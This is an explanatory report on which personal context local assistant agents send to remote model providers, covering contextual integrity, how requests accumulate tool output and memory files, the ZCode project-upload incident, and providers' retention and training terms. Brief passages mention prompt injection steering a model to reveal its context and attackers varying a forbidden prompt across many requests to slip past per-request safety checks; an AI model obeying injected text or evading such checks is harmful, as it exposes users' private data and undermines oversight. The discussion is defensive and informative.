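# Which personal context an assistant agent may appropriately send to a model provider

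## Local agents, remote models and appropriate information flow

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person. It combines a language model, which reads text and writes replies, with tools such as a file reader, a web browser or a mail account. Some agents run on the user's own machine. A prominent example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install themselves and talk to through ordinary chat apps. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of users connecting OpenClaw to their messages, email, calendars and files within weeks of its release. An agent is local-first if its program, memory and files are all on the user's own device, whether the model it calls is local or remote.

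A local agent usually relies on a remote model, which it reaches over the internet. The company that runs this model on its servers and receives the text the agent sends, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is the model provider. An assistant can therefore store every file and note locally and still send the provider a good deal of private text, several times during one small errand. The provider plainly needs some of that text, but the fact that the agent is local does not settle whether the provider should receive the rest.

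### One errand, three requests

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes summarizing recent conversations and producing a to-do list as a typical use of such an agent. Suppose a user types that instruction on her laptop. The agent program sends it to the provider's model, along with the program's standing instructions and some notes it keeps about her. The model responds with a tool call to read the past week's messages, which the program runs on the laptop. The messages include a plumber's quote, a colleague's complaint about a manager and her sister's account of a biopsy. The program sends all the messages to the provider because the model has to determine which ones call for action. The model then makes a second tool call to read her calendar. The program reads the calendar and sends it with the messages again, because the model needs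 both to write the list. The model returns a list that tells her to pay the plumber and call her sister on Thursday, and the program saves it on the laptop.

The model provider has received information about the sister's biopsy twice, although every file is still where it was and the agent has opened no online account or folder.

The errand is one turn, meaning one user instruction and everything the agent does until it replies. It took three requests. A request is one call to the remote model, including all the text sent with it, and that text is the model's context. OpenClaw's *Context* similarly defines context as everything the program sends to the model for a run, including command output, file reads and attachments as well as the conversation. Tool output is what a tool returns to the agent. Here it was the messages and the calendar entries, and in other turns it might be a file's text,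 search results or a command's printout. Zhu and colleagues describe a loop in which the model reasons about what to do and picks an action, the program runs it, and the result joins the context before the model reasons again. Context therefore grows during a turn, which is why the agent sent the information about the biopsy a second time.

Memory means notes about the user that the agent stores on disk and reuses across sessions. These notes become context when the agent loads them into a request. A note that the user has diabetes can stay in a text file on her laptop for months without anyone else seeing it, but the provider receives it with the first request that includes it. Agents load such notes because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, each new task begins with a fresh context, so the model has nothing from earlier tasks unless the program supplies it.

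### Where the agent runs and where the model runs

When people say that an assistant "runs locally", they may mean that the user's own machine runs the agent program and holds its files, history and memory, which is local storage. They may instead mean local inference, in which the user's own hardware runs the model and does the computing that turns a context into an answer.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, runs on the programmer's computer but uses a model that runs at the provider. Anthropic's *Data usage* states both that Claude Code runs locally and that it sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network. The program keeps session transcripts on the programmer's computer in plain text, for 30 days by default. In the web version, the agent also runs remotely, on a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, with a copy of the user's code on it. A programmer who moves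 from the web version to a laptop changes where the files are stored and where the tools run, but the model is still remote.

According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, sessions, memory files and settings stay on the host machine, while messages for the model go to the provider's servers. If a user runs OpenClaw in a remote mode, the host is another machine, so her sessions and memory files are stored there and not on her laptop. The foundation behind the project is separate from the model provider. OpenClaw explains that by default the foundation receives a daily update check with version numbers and similar technical details, but no prompts or messages. A user's conversations can still go to a model company even though the maker of her assistant collects none of them.

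Local inference stops personal context from flowing to the model provider, but a chat app such as WhatsApp or Slack still carries the messages that pass through it. OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studio desktops, and warns that small or heavily compressed models cut the context short and are worse at resisting malicious instructions. OpenClaw can set up and manage a local model by itself, but local models lack the safety filters that hosted models have. For someone with an ordinary laptop and a demanding task, a remote model is often the practical choice, and they still have to decide what to send it.

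### Contextual integrity

Sending private text to an organization can be acceptable, as when people write to a bank or a clinic. Research on agents mostly uses contextual integrity, the theory of Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, to judge which flows of information are acceptable. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) calls it the dominant lens for agent privacy. The theory has critics, but even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article against it, reports a review of scientists' discussions that found uneven understanding of the theory and no dissenters.

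Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, started from surveillance in public, such as shopper cards and closed-circuit cameras. Older theories of privacy handled these cases poorly because the people under observation seemed to have nothing to hide from those around them. Nissenbaum instead tied privacy to the norms of social contexts, which are spheres of life, such as health care, education or friendship, with their own roles, activities and purposes. Information gathering should suit the context, and the information should then move only as the context's norms of distribution allow. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, uses friendship to illustrate the difference between these two requirements. A friend may hear about a person's political opinions, emotions and perhaps sexual history, but isn't thereby entitled to repeat any of it to a third person.

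Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, gives such norms a single form. An informational norm governs the flow of a certain type of information, about a certain person, from one party to another, under certain conditions. That makes five parameters:

- the data subject, the person the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a home address;
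- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes.

The subject, sender and recipient are described by their roles, such as patient, teacher or employer, and one person may be two of these at once. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information flows. Examples include consent and confidentiality, which means the recipient may not pass the information on. Nissenbaum also lists reciprocity, where information flows both ways, as well as need, legal compulsion and sale.

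In Nissenbaum's theory, privacy holds when information flows according to the legitimate norms of its social context, and suffers when the flow breaks them. A norm here is something like a rule, but looser. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) explains that norms may be explicit or tacit, may or may not have the force of law, and may vary between cultures and over time. Nissenbaum (2007) points out that the confidentiality rules of medicine and law are especially concrete examples. The norm against asking colleagues what they earn is unwritten, but most people would notice a breach of it. A landlord, however, may expect a tenant to give details of income, and the tenant who does so gives up no privacy under this theory, because the flow is appropriate. Judging a practice too new to have settled norms requires a further step in the theory.

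Suppose a patient writes an email to her doctor describing an illness, but picks the wrong name from her address book and sends it to her employer.

| Parameter | Email to the doctor | Same email to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | the patient | the patient |
| Sender | the patient | the patient |
| Recipient | her doctor | her employer |
| Information type | an illness and its symptoms | an illness and its symptoms |
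| Transmission principle | in confidence, for treatment | in confidence, for treatment |

Sending the same email to a prospective employer instead turns an ordinary medical exchange into a breach. On Nissenbaum's account, health professionals ought to keep patients' information from prospective employers, among others, and her argument goes beyond the harm to the individual patient. People who fear that their details will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, move from one to the next or stay away, and then health care fails at its purpose. Not every new recipient causes a breach. Nissenbaum (2011) observes in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that patients accept a doctor consulting a specialist, but would be dismayed to learn that the doctor had sold the same facts to a marketing company. An employer may also properly learn that an employee will be away until Monday,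 because that is a different type of information with its own norm.

The example also shows what is wrong with sorting information into public and private. The illness may be disclosed to the doctor and the specialist but not to the marketer, and neither label captures this. Nissenbaum holds that the distinction obscures more than it clarifies, even for information considered public. Court records are public both on paper in a courthouse and online, but putting them online changes who can receive them and on what terms. A street camera films only what any passer-by could see, but it removes reciprocity because the people it films can no longer see who is watching them. Above all, she wants to reject the idea that information is "up for grabs" once it has been shared with anyone.

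Nissenbaum's argument implies that the model provider is a new recipient, and that the flow to it needs its own justification even if the user's email company already stores her messages. There is also no single set of norms for "data sent to AI companies". Nissenbaum denies that the internet is a social context in its own right, since what people do online belongs to health care, work, family life and other spheres, and carries their norms with it. The to-do list errand drew on at least two of these spheres in a single request. The data subject is often someone other than the user, like the sister and the colleague, who never gave the agent any instruction.

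The five parameters may be too few. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has urged her to add a sixth for use, meaning what the recipient does with the information. In 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded", and worried about company takeovers, in which a buyer acquires data that it could never have obtained by asking. Use matters at least as much with a model provider, which might read a message to answer one question or might keep it to train its next model. With five parameters, such limits fit most naturally in the transmission principle, because "for this answer only, then delete" is a condition on the flow, just as "in confidence" is.

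### How much, and to whom

Data minimization is the principle of limiting personal data to what a stated purpose requires. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, six weeks of heart rate, workout and body weight data is too much for answering a question about last night's sleep.

Nissenbaum explicitly distinguishes privacy, as she understands it, from data minimization, and her theory has no presumption against sharing information. A patient who tells her doctor far more than the doctor needs has probably broken no norm, but giving an employer even one word of her diagnosis may break one. For an agent, the two ideas work best as separate tests, because a request can fail either of them. The sister's biopsy might be more than the to-do list required, and even if the list did require it, the provider might be someone who should not receive it on the terms in force.

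Kodathala and colleagues, who built a program that stands between an agent and a person's fitness-tracker data, also distinguish exposure from leakage. Exposure occurs when personal information enters the model's input, while leakage occurs when the model's output, through the agent's messages or actions, passes that information to someone who should not have it. In the errand, exposure happened when the sister's message went into the second request. Leakage would have happened if the agent had then mentioned the biopsy in a reply to the plumber.

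Kodathala and colleagues note that most privacy evaluations of language-model agents measure leakage, meaning private information revealed in an agent's output. An agent could score perfectly on these evaluations by never mentioning a user's biopsy to anyone, yet still have sent the details to the model provider. Sending less to the model also reduces leakage, because a model cannot repeat a private detail it never received. Models have been unreliable at withholding the details they do receive. In 2024 tests that Kodathala and colleagues cite, two strong models leaked private information in roughly 26% to 39% of cases even when instructed to protect privacy. Hostile text in a web page or an email can also steer a model into revealing whatever is in its context.

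With local inference, the text stays on the user's own machine. With a remote model, a company has the text, outside the user's control, "whatever the model does next", as Kodathala and colleagues put it. The agent's choice of context determines what the provider receives, and this disclosure is an information flow like any other, with five parameters. In the biopsy example, the data subject is the sister, the sender is the agent acting for the user, the recipient is the model provider and the information type is a medical test. The provider's terms and the user's settings determine the fifth parameter, the transmission principle.

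## What a single request to the model contains

In a typical turn, the user types one line and reads one answer. In between, the program may put together several long requests that she never sees.

Suppose the user from the to-do list errand asks OpenClaw which bills she has to pay before her next payday. The turn might take four requests:

| Request | What the program adds | What the model returns |
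|---|---|---|
| 1 | standing instructions, tool descriptions, her profile and memory files, the conversation so far, her question | a call to search her daily notes |
| 2 | the matching notes, which mention three bills | a call to list her documents folder |
| 3 | the names of the files in the folder | a call to read the latest pay slip |
| 4 | the full text of the pay slip | the answer |

As in the to-do list errand, each request repeats what went into the ones before it. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined how 12 agents, OpenClaw among them, assemble their context, and they write the basic rule as

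$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i; E)$$

Here $C_i$ is the context in round $i$, $T_i$ is the set of tools the model picks, and $\mathrm{exec}(T_i; E)$ is the output from running them in the environment $E$, such as the user's laptop. A program may keep only part of an output, but the rule never removes old text. The model needed one date from the pay slip, but the tool returned the whole file, so the model also received her salary, her employer's name and her tax deductions.

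### What loads every time and what waits

A request begins with standing text called the system prompt, which OpenClaw rebuilds for every run. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, it contains guidance on tools and safety, the working directory, the user's time zone if known, and a line about the host machine and its operating system. Files from the agent's workspace folder follow. AGENTS.md contains operating rules, SOUL.md describes a personality, USER.md describes the user, and MEMORY.md, if it exists, holds long-term memory. A tutorial by the programming site freeCodeCamp includes a sample USER.md that lists the user's name, time zone, and electricity, internet and insurance companies. In OpenClaw's ordinary setup, these files go to the model provider even when the user only asks about the weather.

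By default, OpenClaw includes at most 20,000 characters from any one file and 60,000 characters (roughly 10,000 English words) from all files combined. It shortens longer files in the prompt but leaves the originals on disk, where the model can still look up the rest. The limits apply only to length, so they don't keep out short sensitive details such as a one-line diagnosis.

OpenClaw keeps daily notes in a separate memory folder, with one file per day, and usually includes them in a request only after the model calls a tool to search or read them. The exception is when the user types only "/new" or "/reset". OpenClaw may then put the last few days' notes at the start of the first turn, so a user trying to start fresh can end up sending them without any search.

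Skills are instruction files for particular jobs. The program lists their names and descriptions in the prompt, and the model opens a skill's full text when it needs it.

When OpenClaw runs on top of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it still sends USER.md but normally replaces MEMORY.md with a short note on how to search that file. If the memory tools are unavailable, it sends MEMORY.md itself, within its size limits. Sub-agents, helpers that do part of a task for the main agent, get only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, a file of notes on tools. OpenClaw's stated reason is to keep their context small, but this limit also lets them work without the user's profile.

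Claude Code loads a memory file named CLAUDE.md. Li and colleagues describe two levels of such files in coding agents. The user-level file loads at every launch, and the project-level file loads only when the agent starts in that project's folder. If a programmer puts facts about a client only in the project file, they won't load in sessions on other projects. Some agents also gather details of their environment, including the tree of folder and file names and recent messages from Git, the program that records changes to a project. Those messages can name colleagues and customers.

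Some requests are sent without the user asking for anything. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a periodic check for things that need attention, and freeCodeCamp's sample settings run it every 30 minutes between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., or about 32 times a day. OpenClaw builds a system prompt for every run, so each one would ordinarily include her profile and memory.

### One pay slip, 37 times

A session is a series of turns that share one growing context. Say the payday question opens a session that takes 40 requests, as she moves on to a holiday booking and a letter to her landlord. The program read the pay slip at step 3, after the third request, so the text is in the model's input for the remaining 37 requests. A tool output that arrives after request *k* of *N* goes into *N* − *k* requests, unless the program removes it. MEMORY.md was there from the start, so it goes into all 40.

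The 37 requests disclose her salary to the provider only once, at request 4, because the other 36 repeat the same pay slip. The repetition still matters. Each request gives the provider another chance to log the text, and the pay slip is still in the model's context when it drafts the letter to the landlord, where the salary could leak. OpenClaw also works with models from several companies. If she switches to another company's model at request 30, that company receives the pay slip with the rest of the history, though the payday question was settled long before. The timing of any removal also matters a lot. Removing the pay slip before request 4 avoids all 37 transmissions, but if it is removed just before request 20, 16 have already happened.

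Forty requests is a plausible number, at least for programmers. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs that Claude Code and Codex had kept for 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The logs cover 4,265 sessions, with about 357,000 requests and 433,000 tool calls. (A request here is one call to the model, which the paper calls a "step". The paper uses "request" for a whole turn.) A turn took 8.8 requests and 10.8 tool calls on average. A few very long turns raised the averages considerably, since the median turn had only two tool calls. Sessions averaged more than 80 requests, and in a tenth of them tool results alone triggered 135 or more.

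The context was longer than in the previous request 99.6% of the time in Claude Code and 96.6% of the time in Codex. When it grew, it gained an average of 1,700 to 1,850 tokens. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word. The median request contained about 119,000 tokens that the provider had already processed, about the length of a novel, and 875 that it still had to process. The model replied with 214.

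These figures allow a rough estimate for the 40-request session. If the first request has *S* tokens and each later one adds *g*, the model's total input over *N* requests is

$$N S + g\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

If the first request contains 20,000 tokens, a modest assumption, and each later one adds 1,750, the 40th contains about 88,000. All 40 together contain almost 2.2 million, about 25 times as many. The developers in *TraceLab* were doing research programming, and an assistant that looks up bills probably needs fewer requests per turn. Its sessions can still last a long time. Among the programmers, one session in a hundred stayed open for more than eight days.

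### Caches and stored conversations

Providers avoid redoing all this work by caching. As a model reads text, it computes intermediate results for every token. The provider can save the results for the opening part of a request, the prefix, and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. In *TraceLab*, 95.7% of all input tokens came from such a cache, at about a tenth of the price of fresh input. The cache often expires while the user is reading or thinking. The cached share was 97.5% when a tool result triggered the request and 84.4% when the user did.

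Caching saves computation, but the agent still sends the text. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) makes this point about agents' network traffic and adds that a service that keeps the context on its own servers may also reduce transmission. The agent then sends only the new text and a reference to the stored conversation. The pay slip crosses the network once, but it is still in the model's input 37 times because the provider adds it back for every request. The provider has to store the conversation between requests, so a smaller upload can come with a longer-lived copy at the provider. How long that copy lasts depends on the provider's terms.

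Caching also gives developers a reason to leave old tool output in the context. If the program deletes the pay slip from the middle, the text after that point no longer matches the cached version, and the provider has to process it again at full price. OpenClaw therefore puts the stable workspace files first in its prompts, followed by the parts that change from turn to turn.

Measuring network traffic in bytes gives a different result from counting tokens. Bouazizi, who works at Qualcomm, analyzes tests made for 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards. In one of them, a test program gave short tasks to a personal assistant agent that ran locally and called a hosted model, for 200 turns under ten network conditions. The tasks averaged 144 bytes, about two sentences. Per turn, the agent uploaded about 176 kilobytes to the internet, more than a thousand times the size of the task,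 and downloaded about 354 kilobytes. The upload was this large mainly because requests include the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the accumulated context. Not all of it went to the model provider, since the count includes connection overhead and traffic to the agent's other online services.

So the agent downloaded twice as much as it uploaded, although a draft 3GPP report had listed upload-heavy agent traffic among its initial findings. This seems to contradict the coding logs, where the model's input was hundreds of times longer than its output, but much of the difference comes from how the data is packaged. In the chat tests, Bouazizi reports about 5 bytes per token in a request but around 400 per token in a streamed response, because the service wraps each fragment of the answer in formatting data. Web pages that the tools fetch also count as downloads. At 5 bytes per token,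 176 kilobytes can hold about 35,000 tokens of context, while a much larger download may hold a short answer, so data usage reveals little about how much personal text has left the laptop.

### What a summary removes

When the context nears the model's limit, the program replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If this happens after request 25, the pay slip has already been in 22 requests, and later requests no longer include its full text. The summary may still state her salary, since that seems useful for planning her bills. The model usually writes the summary, so the old text goes to the provider once more.

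Compaction doesn't change what the provider already holds, and it leaves the pay slip on the laptop, where the agent can read it again. The next system prompt includes the standing files again. Anything the agent saves to MEMORY.md can also return in every later session, and the instructions in freeCodeCamp's tutorial tell it to save new recurring bills there.

In *TraceLab*, only 9.7% of sessions had at least one compaction, and 86.5% of compactions came in the middle of a turn, while the user waited for the agent to finish. Codex also made smaller cuts, shortening its context at the start of nearly a third of turns, while Claude Code did so in under 2%. A program can evidently drop old text well before it has to, but these cuts depend on how each product manages length, and they are more likely to remove a long, harmless printout than a short, sensitive line.

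### Details that nobody typed

The user could have guessed that a question about payday would lead to her pay slip, but other details get into the context unexpectedly. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes the kind of case an audit of agent logs can turn up. While debugging an experiment, an agent ran "ps", which lists the programs running on a computer. The output included the full command that had started the experiment, which contained an access key for a paid AI service as a fallback value for a setting. The program added this to the context like any other tool output, and the key stayed there over the following turns.

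The key appeared in the output of a command that listed programs. Nobody had typed it into the chat, and the agent had not opened a password file. Asking the user for permission to run the command would probably not have helped much, because listing programs sounds harmless and the user would have had to decide before the key appeared. Xia and Park point out that a scanner looking for a plain "api_key=" would miss it too, and they propose replacing such values before the text leaves the machine.

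Personal information can reach the provider the same way. Another of their examples is a file at the path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`. Even if the agent never opens the file, a list of file names like the one in request 3 of the payday errand gives the provider the user's name, her company and a strong hint that Bob is about to lose his job.

### Uploads that are not model requests

Agent software may also send data to build a search index, report usage and errors (telemetry) or make a backup. This data doesn't have to pass through the model's context. OpenClaw's "/context list" command shows how much each workspace file adds to the context, but it doesn't show data sent outside the context.

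Apart from the daily update check, OpenClaw sends little to its makers. OpenClaw's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the phone apps and browser extension contain no analytics or crash-reporting components. It warns that a phone's operating system may copy app data into a backup, and that voice features may pass audio to the platform's speech service. OpenClaw recommends that users back up the agent's workspace to a private online repository, such as one on GitHub. Someone who follows this advice gives the hosting company USER.md, MEMORY.md and every daily note at once, including notes that the model provider would have received only when the model looked them up.

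In September 2026, ZCode, a desktop coding app from the Chinese model company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), turned out to be making a far larger upload. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) describes how the developer ferstar, while freeing disk space, found a 313-megabyte encrypted archive of a commercial project and a counter showing 564 failed uploads. He took the app apart and found that it requested upload credentials and an encryption key from Z.ai's server, packed up the project folder, encrypted it and sent the archive to Alibaba Cloud storage. Only the server had the key to open it, so ferstar could not decrypt the file on his own disk.

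The archive contained far more than the code a model might need to answer a question. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако* that Git data made up 86.6% of the volume of one snapshot of 42,411 files. Git's history can contain passwords that a programmer deleted from the current files long ago. Antipov adds that, contrary to more alarming versions of the story, the 313-megabyte archive exceeded a size limit and never left the computer. But the server did accept a separate test project of 538 files, so the upload mechanism worked.

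ZCode uploaded snapshots of the user's project separately from its requests to the model. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) reports that ZCode took these snapshots before each question and at the end of each task, up to 62 times in one session. One setting controlled whether Z.ai could train on the data and another controlled whether the server indexed the snapshots it received, but neither stopped the packing and uploading. The privacy policy mentioned text, files and code that users submit in conversation, but not copies of the whole project.

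Z.ai apologized the same day. *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company traced the uploads to a repository indexing feature that was on by default after launch. Generating a project's wiki page in the cloud could trigger an upload. The company told users that it destroyed the data as soon as the page was ready. Version 3.14.0 then removed the feature and the upload code. According to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026), one outside body found no data in the storage area and another confirmed its deletion. Z.ai denied having trained models on the data, but neither the full audit reports nor any account of whether someone had opened the archives had been published.

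ferstar argued that a key which only the server can use has a single purpose, to let the server read the code at will. That goes further than the evidence. A wiki page made in the cloud also requires a copy that the server can read, so the key fits the company's explanation too. The explanation is weaker on the Git history, which Z.ai had not accounted for when DoNews compared its statement with the findings. Z.ai has since published ZCode's source code, but only from the repaired version on, as Antipov observes, so outsiders can inspect the present program and not the old uploader. Nor was ZCode alone. In July, xAI's coding assistant Grok Build had also sent whole projects with their history to the cloud, even for tasks that did not require reading the code.

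TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) summarizes the terms Z.ai set out for model requests after the dispute. In standard calls, the company would use inputs and outputs only for the current request and would not store them. Such a promise covers the text in a request but would not have covered a project archive that the same app had put in a storage account.

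## What the provider may do with what it receives

After the ZCode dispute, Z.ai promised to use the text of a standard model request once and not store it. Under their usual terms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep some of what they receive for anywhere from hours to years, depending largely on the kind of account the agent signs in with.

### From arrival to deletion

When the agent sends the pay slip from the payday errand, encryption protects it across the internet, but the provider's servers decrypt it because an ordinary model service works on readable text. While the model answers, the pay slip is in the memory of machines that the provider's engineers administer, though normally nobody reads it at this stage.

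The provider may then cache its intermediate results. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company holds them in memory and deletes them promptly after the cache expires. OpenAI may encrypt them and keep them for up to 24 hours in storage on the machine that ran the model.

Stored conversations can last much longer. If an agent uses OpenAI's Responses interface, OpenAI keeps the response data for at least 30 days unless the program turns storage off. With the Conversations interface, it keeps the text until someone deletes it. Anthropic's counterpart, called message threads, keeps the conversation in encrypted memory and deletes it within an hour of its last use. The agent's developer chooses among these, and the user usually can't tell from the chat window which one the agent uses.

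Providers also log text to look for misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of all use of its developer interface for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or suspicious. For the Gemini developer interface, Google keeps the prompt, any context sent with it and the answer for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Authorized Google employees may read any text that filters flag.

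Anthropic's retention rule for developers is less clear. The company describes prompts and outputs as "not retained by default", yet its settings label 30-day retention as standard, and customers must ask the sales team for a guarantee of no storage. With an ordinary API key, it is safer to assume 30-day retention.

Anthropic requires that data from its strongest models, the Mythos and Fable series, be retained for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping one works, and checking each request alone would miss the pattern. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, for example after a classifier flags it, and each access is recorded in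 a log they cannot alter.

A flag also extends the storage period. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even if the customer's contract otherwise rules out storage. On consumer accounts, it may keep the classifier's scores for up to seven years. Classifiers make mistakes, so a harmless conversation can be flagged and kept longer.

### Subscriptions and developer keys

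A user can pay for a model by subscribing to the provider's chat app or by opening a developer account, which gives her a secret key and charges her by the token. Many local agents accept either. Her choice also determines which of the provider's terms apply.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* applies the consumer terms when someone uses Claude Code with a Free, Pro or Max account. With a key from a commercial account, the commercial terms apply, even on the same laptop. OpenAI's Codex also accepts either a ChatGPT login or a key. For OpenClaw, which comes from another maker, the model provider's policies govern whatever the agent forwards. A user who connects such an agent to her personal subscription should assume that the consumer terms apply.

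OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* set out those companies' consumer rules. Google's notice covers only its own Gemini apps, but a local agent normally reaches Gemini with a developer key.

| Account | How long the company keeps the text | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in training data | only if the user allows it |
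| OpenAI, consumer | until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | on by default |
| Google, consumer | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the "Keep Activity" setting off | yes, while "Keep Activity" is on |
| Anthropic, developer key | 30 days as the standard setting | only with express permission |
| OpenAI, developer key | misuse logs up to 30 days; stored conversations by interface | only if the customer opts in |
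| Google, developer key | misuse logs for 55 days | not from these logs |

The three companies get permission to train in different ways. OpenAI may use the content of individual ChatGPT users to improve its models unless they opt out. Anthropic made its existing users choose whether to allow training, and after October 8, 2025 they could not keep using Claude until they did. If a user later turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using their old and new chats for future training, but it cannot remove them from a model it has already trained.

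Google uses human reviewers, some of them from outside companies, to read a sample of consumer chats and suggest better answers. It keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her history. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before passing it to outside reviewers, but this protects her less if her assistant attached a profile and a pay slip, since both contain her name. Anthropic stores training data for five years in de-identified form, and the same problem arises wherever de-identification misses names in the text.

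Sending feedback can override the user's settings. If she turns off "Keep Activity" and then rates an answer in Gemini, Google may collect her last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. It may keep the reviewed material for up to three years. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

With a developer key, what the provider may do with requests can depend on whether the use is paid. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google did not use paid requests to improve its products. It did use requests made on the free quota for this purpose, and human reviewers could read the text. Google told developers not to submit personal information on the free quota, and kept that warning in a later version. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the paid terms also covered free use. Elsewhere, a person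 who tried out an agent on a free Gemini key accepted terms much closer to those of a consumer chat app.

It also matters whose key the agent uses. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs of whole exchanges, which belong to the developer and which Google turns on by default for most calls in projects created since October 26, 2026. If the user owns the project, she can read the logs herself. If a friend or a small company set up the agent on their key, they can read her requests. Employers may also hold records. Anthropic offers organizations a compliance interface, under which it stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' own machines for six years by default.

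### Contracts with no retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider stores neither prompts nor answers once it has responded. OpenAI and Anthropic grant ZDR to organizations that apply and qualify. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic also excludes its consumer plans, even when customers use them in Claude Code. Most people who run an agent at home will therefore not have ZDR.

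A customer with ZDR can still lose its protection by accident, because Anthropic's arrangement covers only some features and often nothing blocks a request that uses an excluded one. Anthropic keeps no copy of the pay slip if an agent puts it into an ordinary request, but if the agent uploads it through the Files interface, Anthropic keeps the file until someone deletes it or it expires. Code that runs on Anthropic's servers can leave data there for up to 30 days. Anthropic also retains the results of its safety classifiers under these contracts, so a record of how a program judged the text can remain after the text is gone.

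In 2026, monitoring of the strongest models came into conflict with these contracts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had imposed its 30-day rule on business customers, while OpenAI was testing a way to look for patterns across requests without letting its staff see them.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this system, Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the text on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine related exchanges together, and if they find a risk, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and decides whether to share the underlying text, for instance in an appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only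 the customer has.

Anthropic then developed a similar design, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, in which the monitoring records can be stored in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer's staff for review. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 companies, including the largest US banks. Both schemes suit organizations with a security team and their own cloud storage, but offer little to an individual user.

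Both companies have kept exceptions. OpenAI may withdraw a model from ZDR for particular customers after notifying them in writing. One form of withdrawal lets it keep encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. Another lets its staff read text that classifiers flag, in order to investigate or prevent severe risks. Whatever the contract, OpenAI also scans every image and file for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review, because US law obliges it to report apparent cases. If the scan flagged a family photograph by mistake, a reviewer would see it.

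According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, customers of its cloud platform must take specific steps in several areas to get zero data retention. For most of its own models on the platform, Google logs only prompts that a classifier finds suspicious and keeps them for up to 90 days. It exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging by default.

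### Court orders and breaches

A court can order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve user content as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and developer access, including chats that users had deleted. The order did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, and it did not affect requests under zero data retention (ZDR) because OpenAI had not stored them.

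The duty to preserve new content ended on September 26, 2025, but a month later OpenAI was still holding some data from April to September. It limited access to a small legal and security team and said it would not hand this data over at that time. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million older ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The people who wrote those conversations were not parties to the case. In the payday errand, a preservation order could require the provider to keep the pay slip long after the 30 days the user had read about.

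Whoever obtains text in a breach can keep it indefinitely. In 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Xia and Park cite this case to show that ordinary malfunctions can expose a provider's copies to strangers. Short retention limits the damage because an intruder cannot steal text the provider has already deleted, but it doesn't protect a request the provider is processing during the breach.

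### Services between the agent and the provider

Some agents send requests to a routing service, which forwards them to one of many models. This gives the user a single bill and lets the agent switch models when one is busy. It also adds a recipient of the user's data, because these services ordinarily decrypt a request before passing it on.

Vercel, whose AI Gateway is one such service, deletes prompts and answers as soon as a request is complete, but keeps metadata such as the model, provider, token count, cost and duration. By default, it ignores providers' retention policies when choosing where to send a request. Customers can ask for zero data retention (ZDR) routing, in which case Vercel relies on what each provider has stated in its own policy or in its agreement with Vercel. A router's promise to delete therefore covers only the router's copy, and without ZDR routing the user may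 not know which provider's terms govern the other copy.

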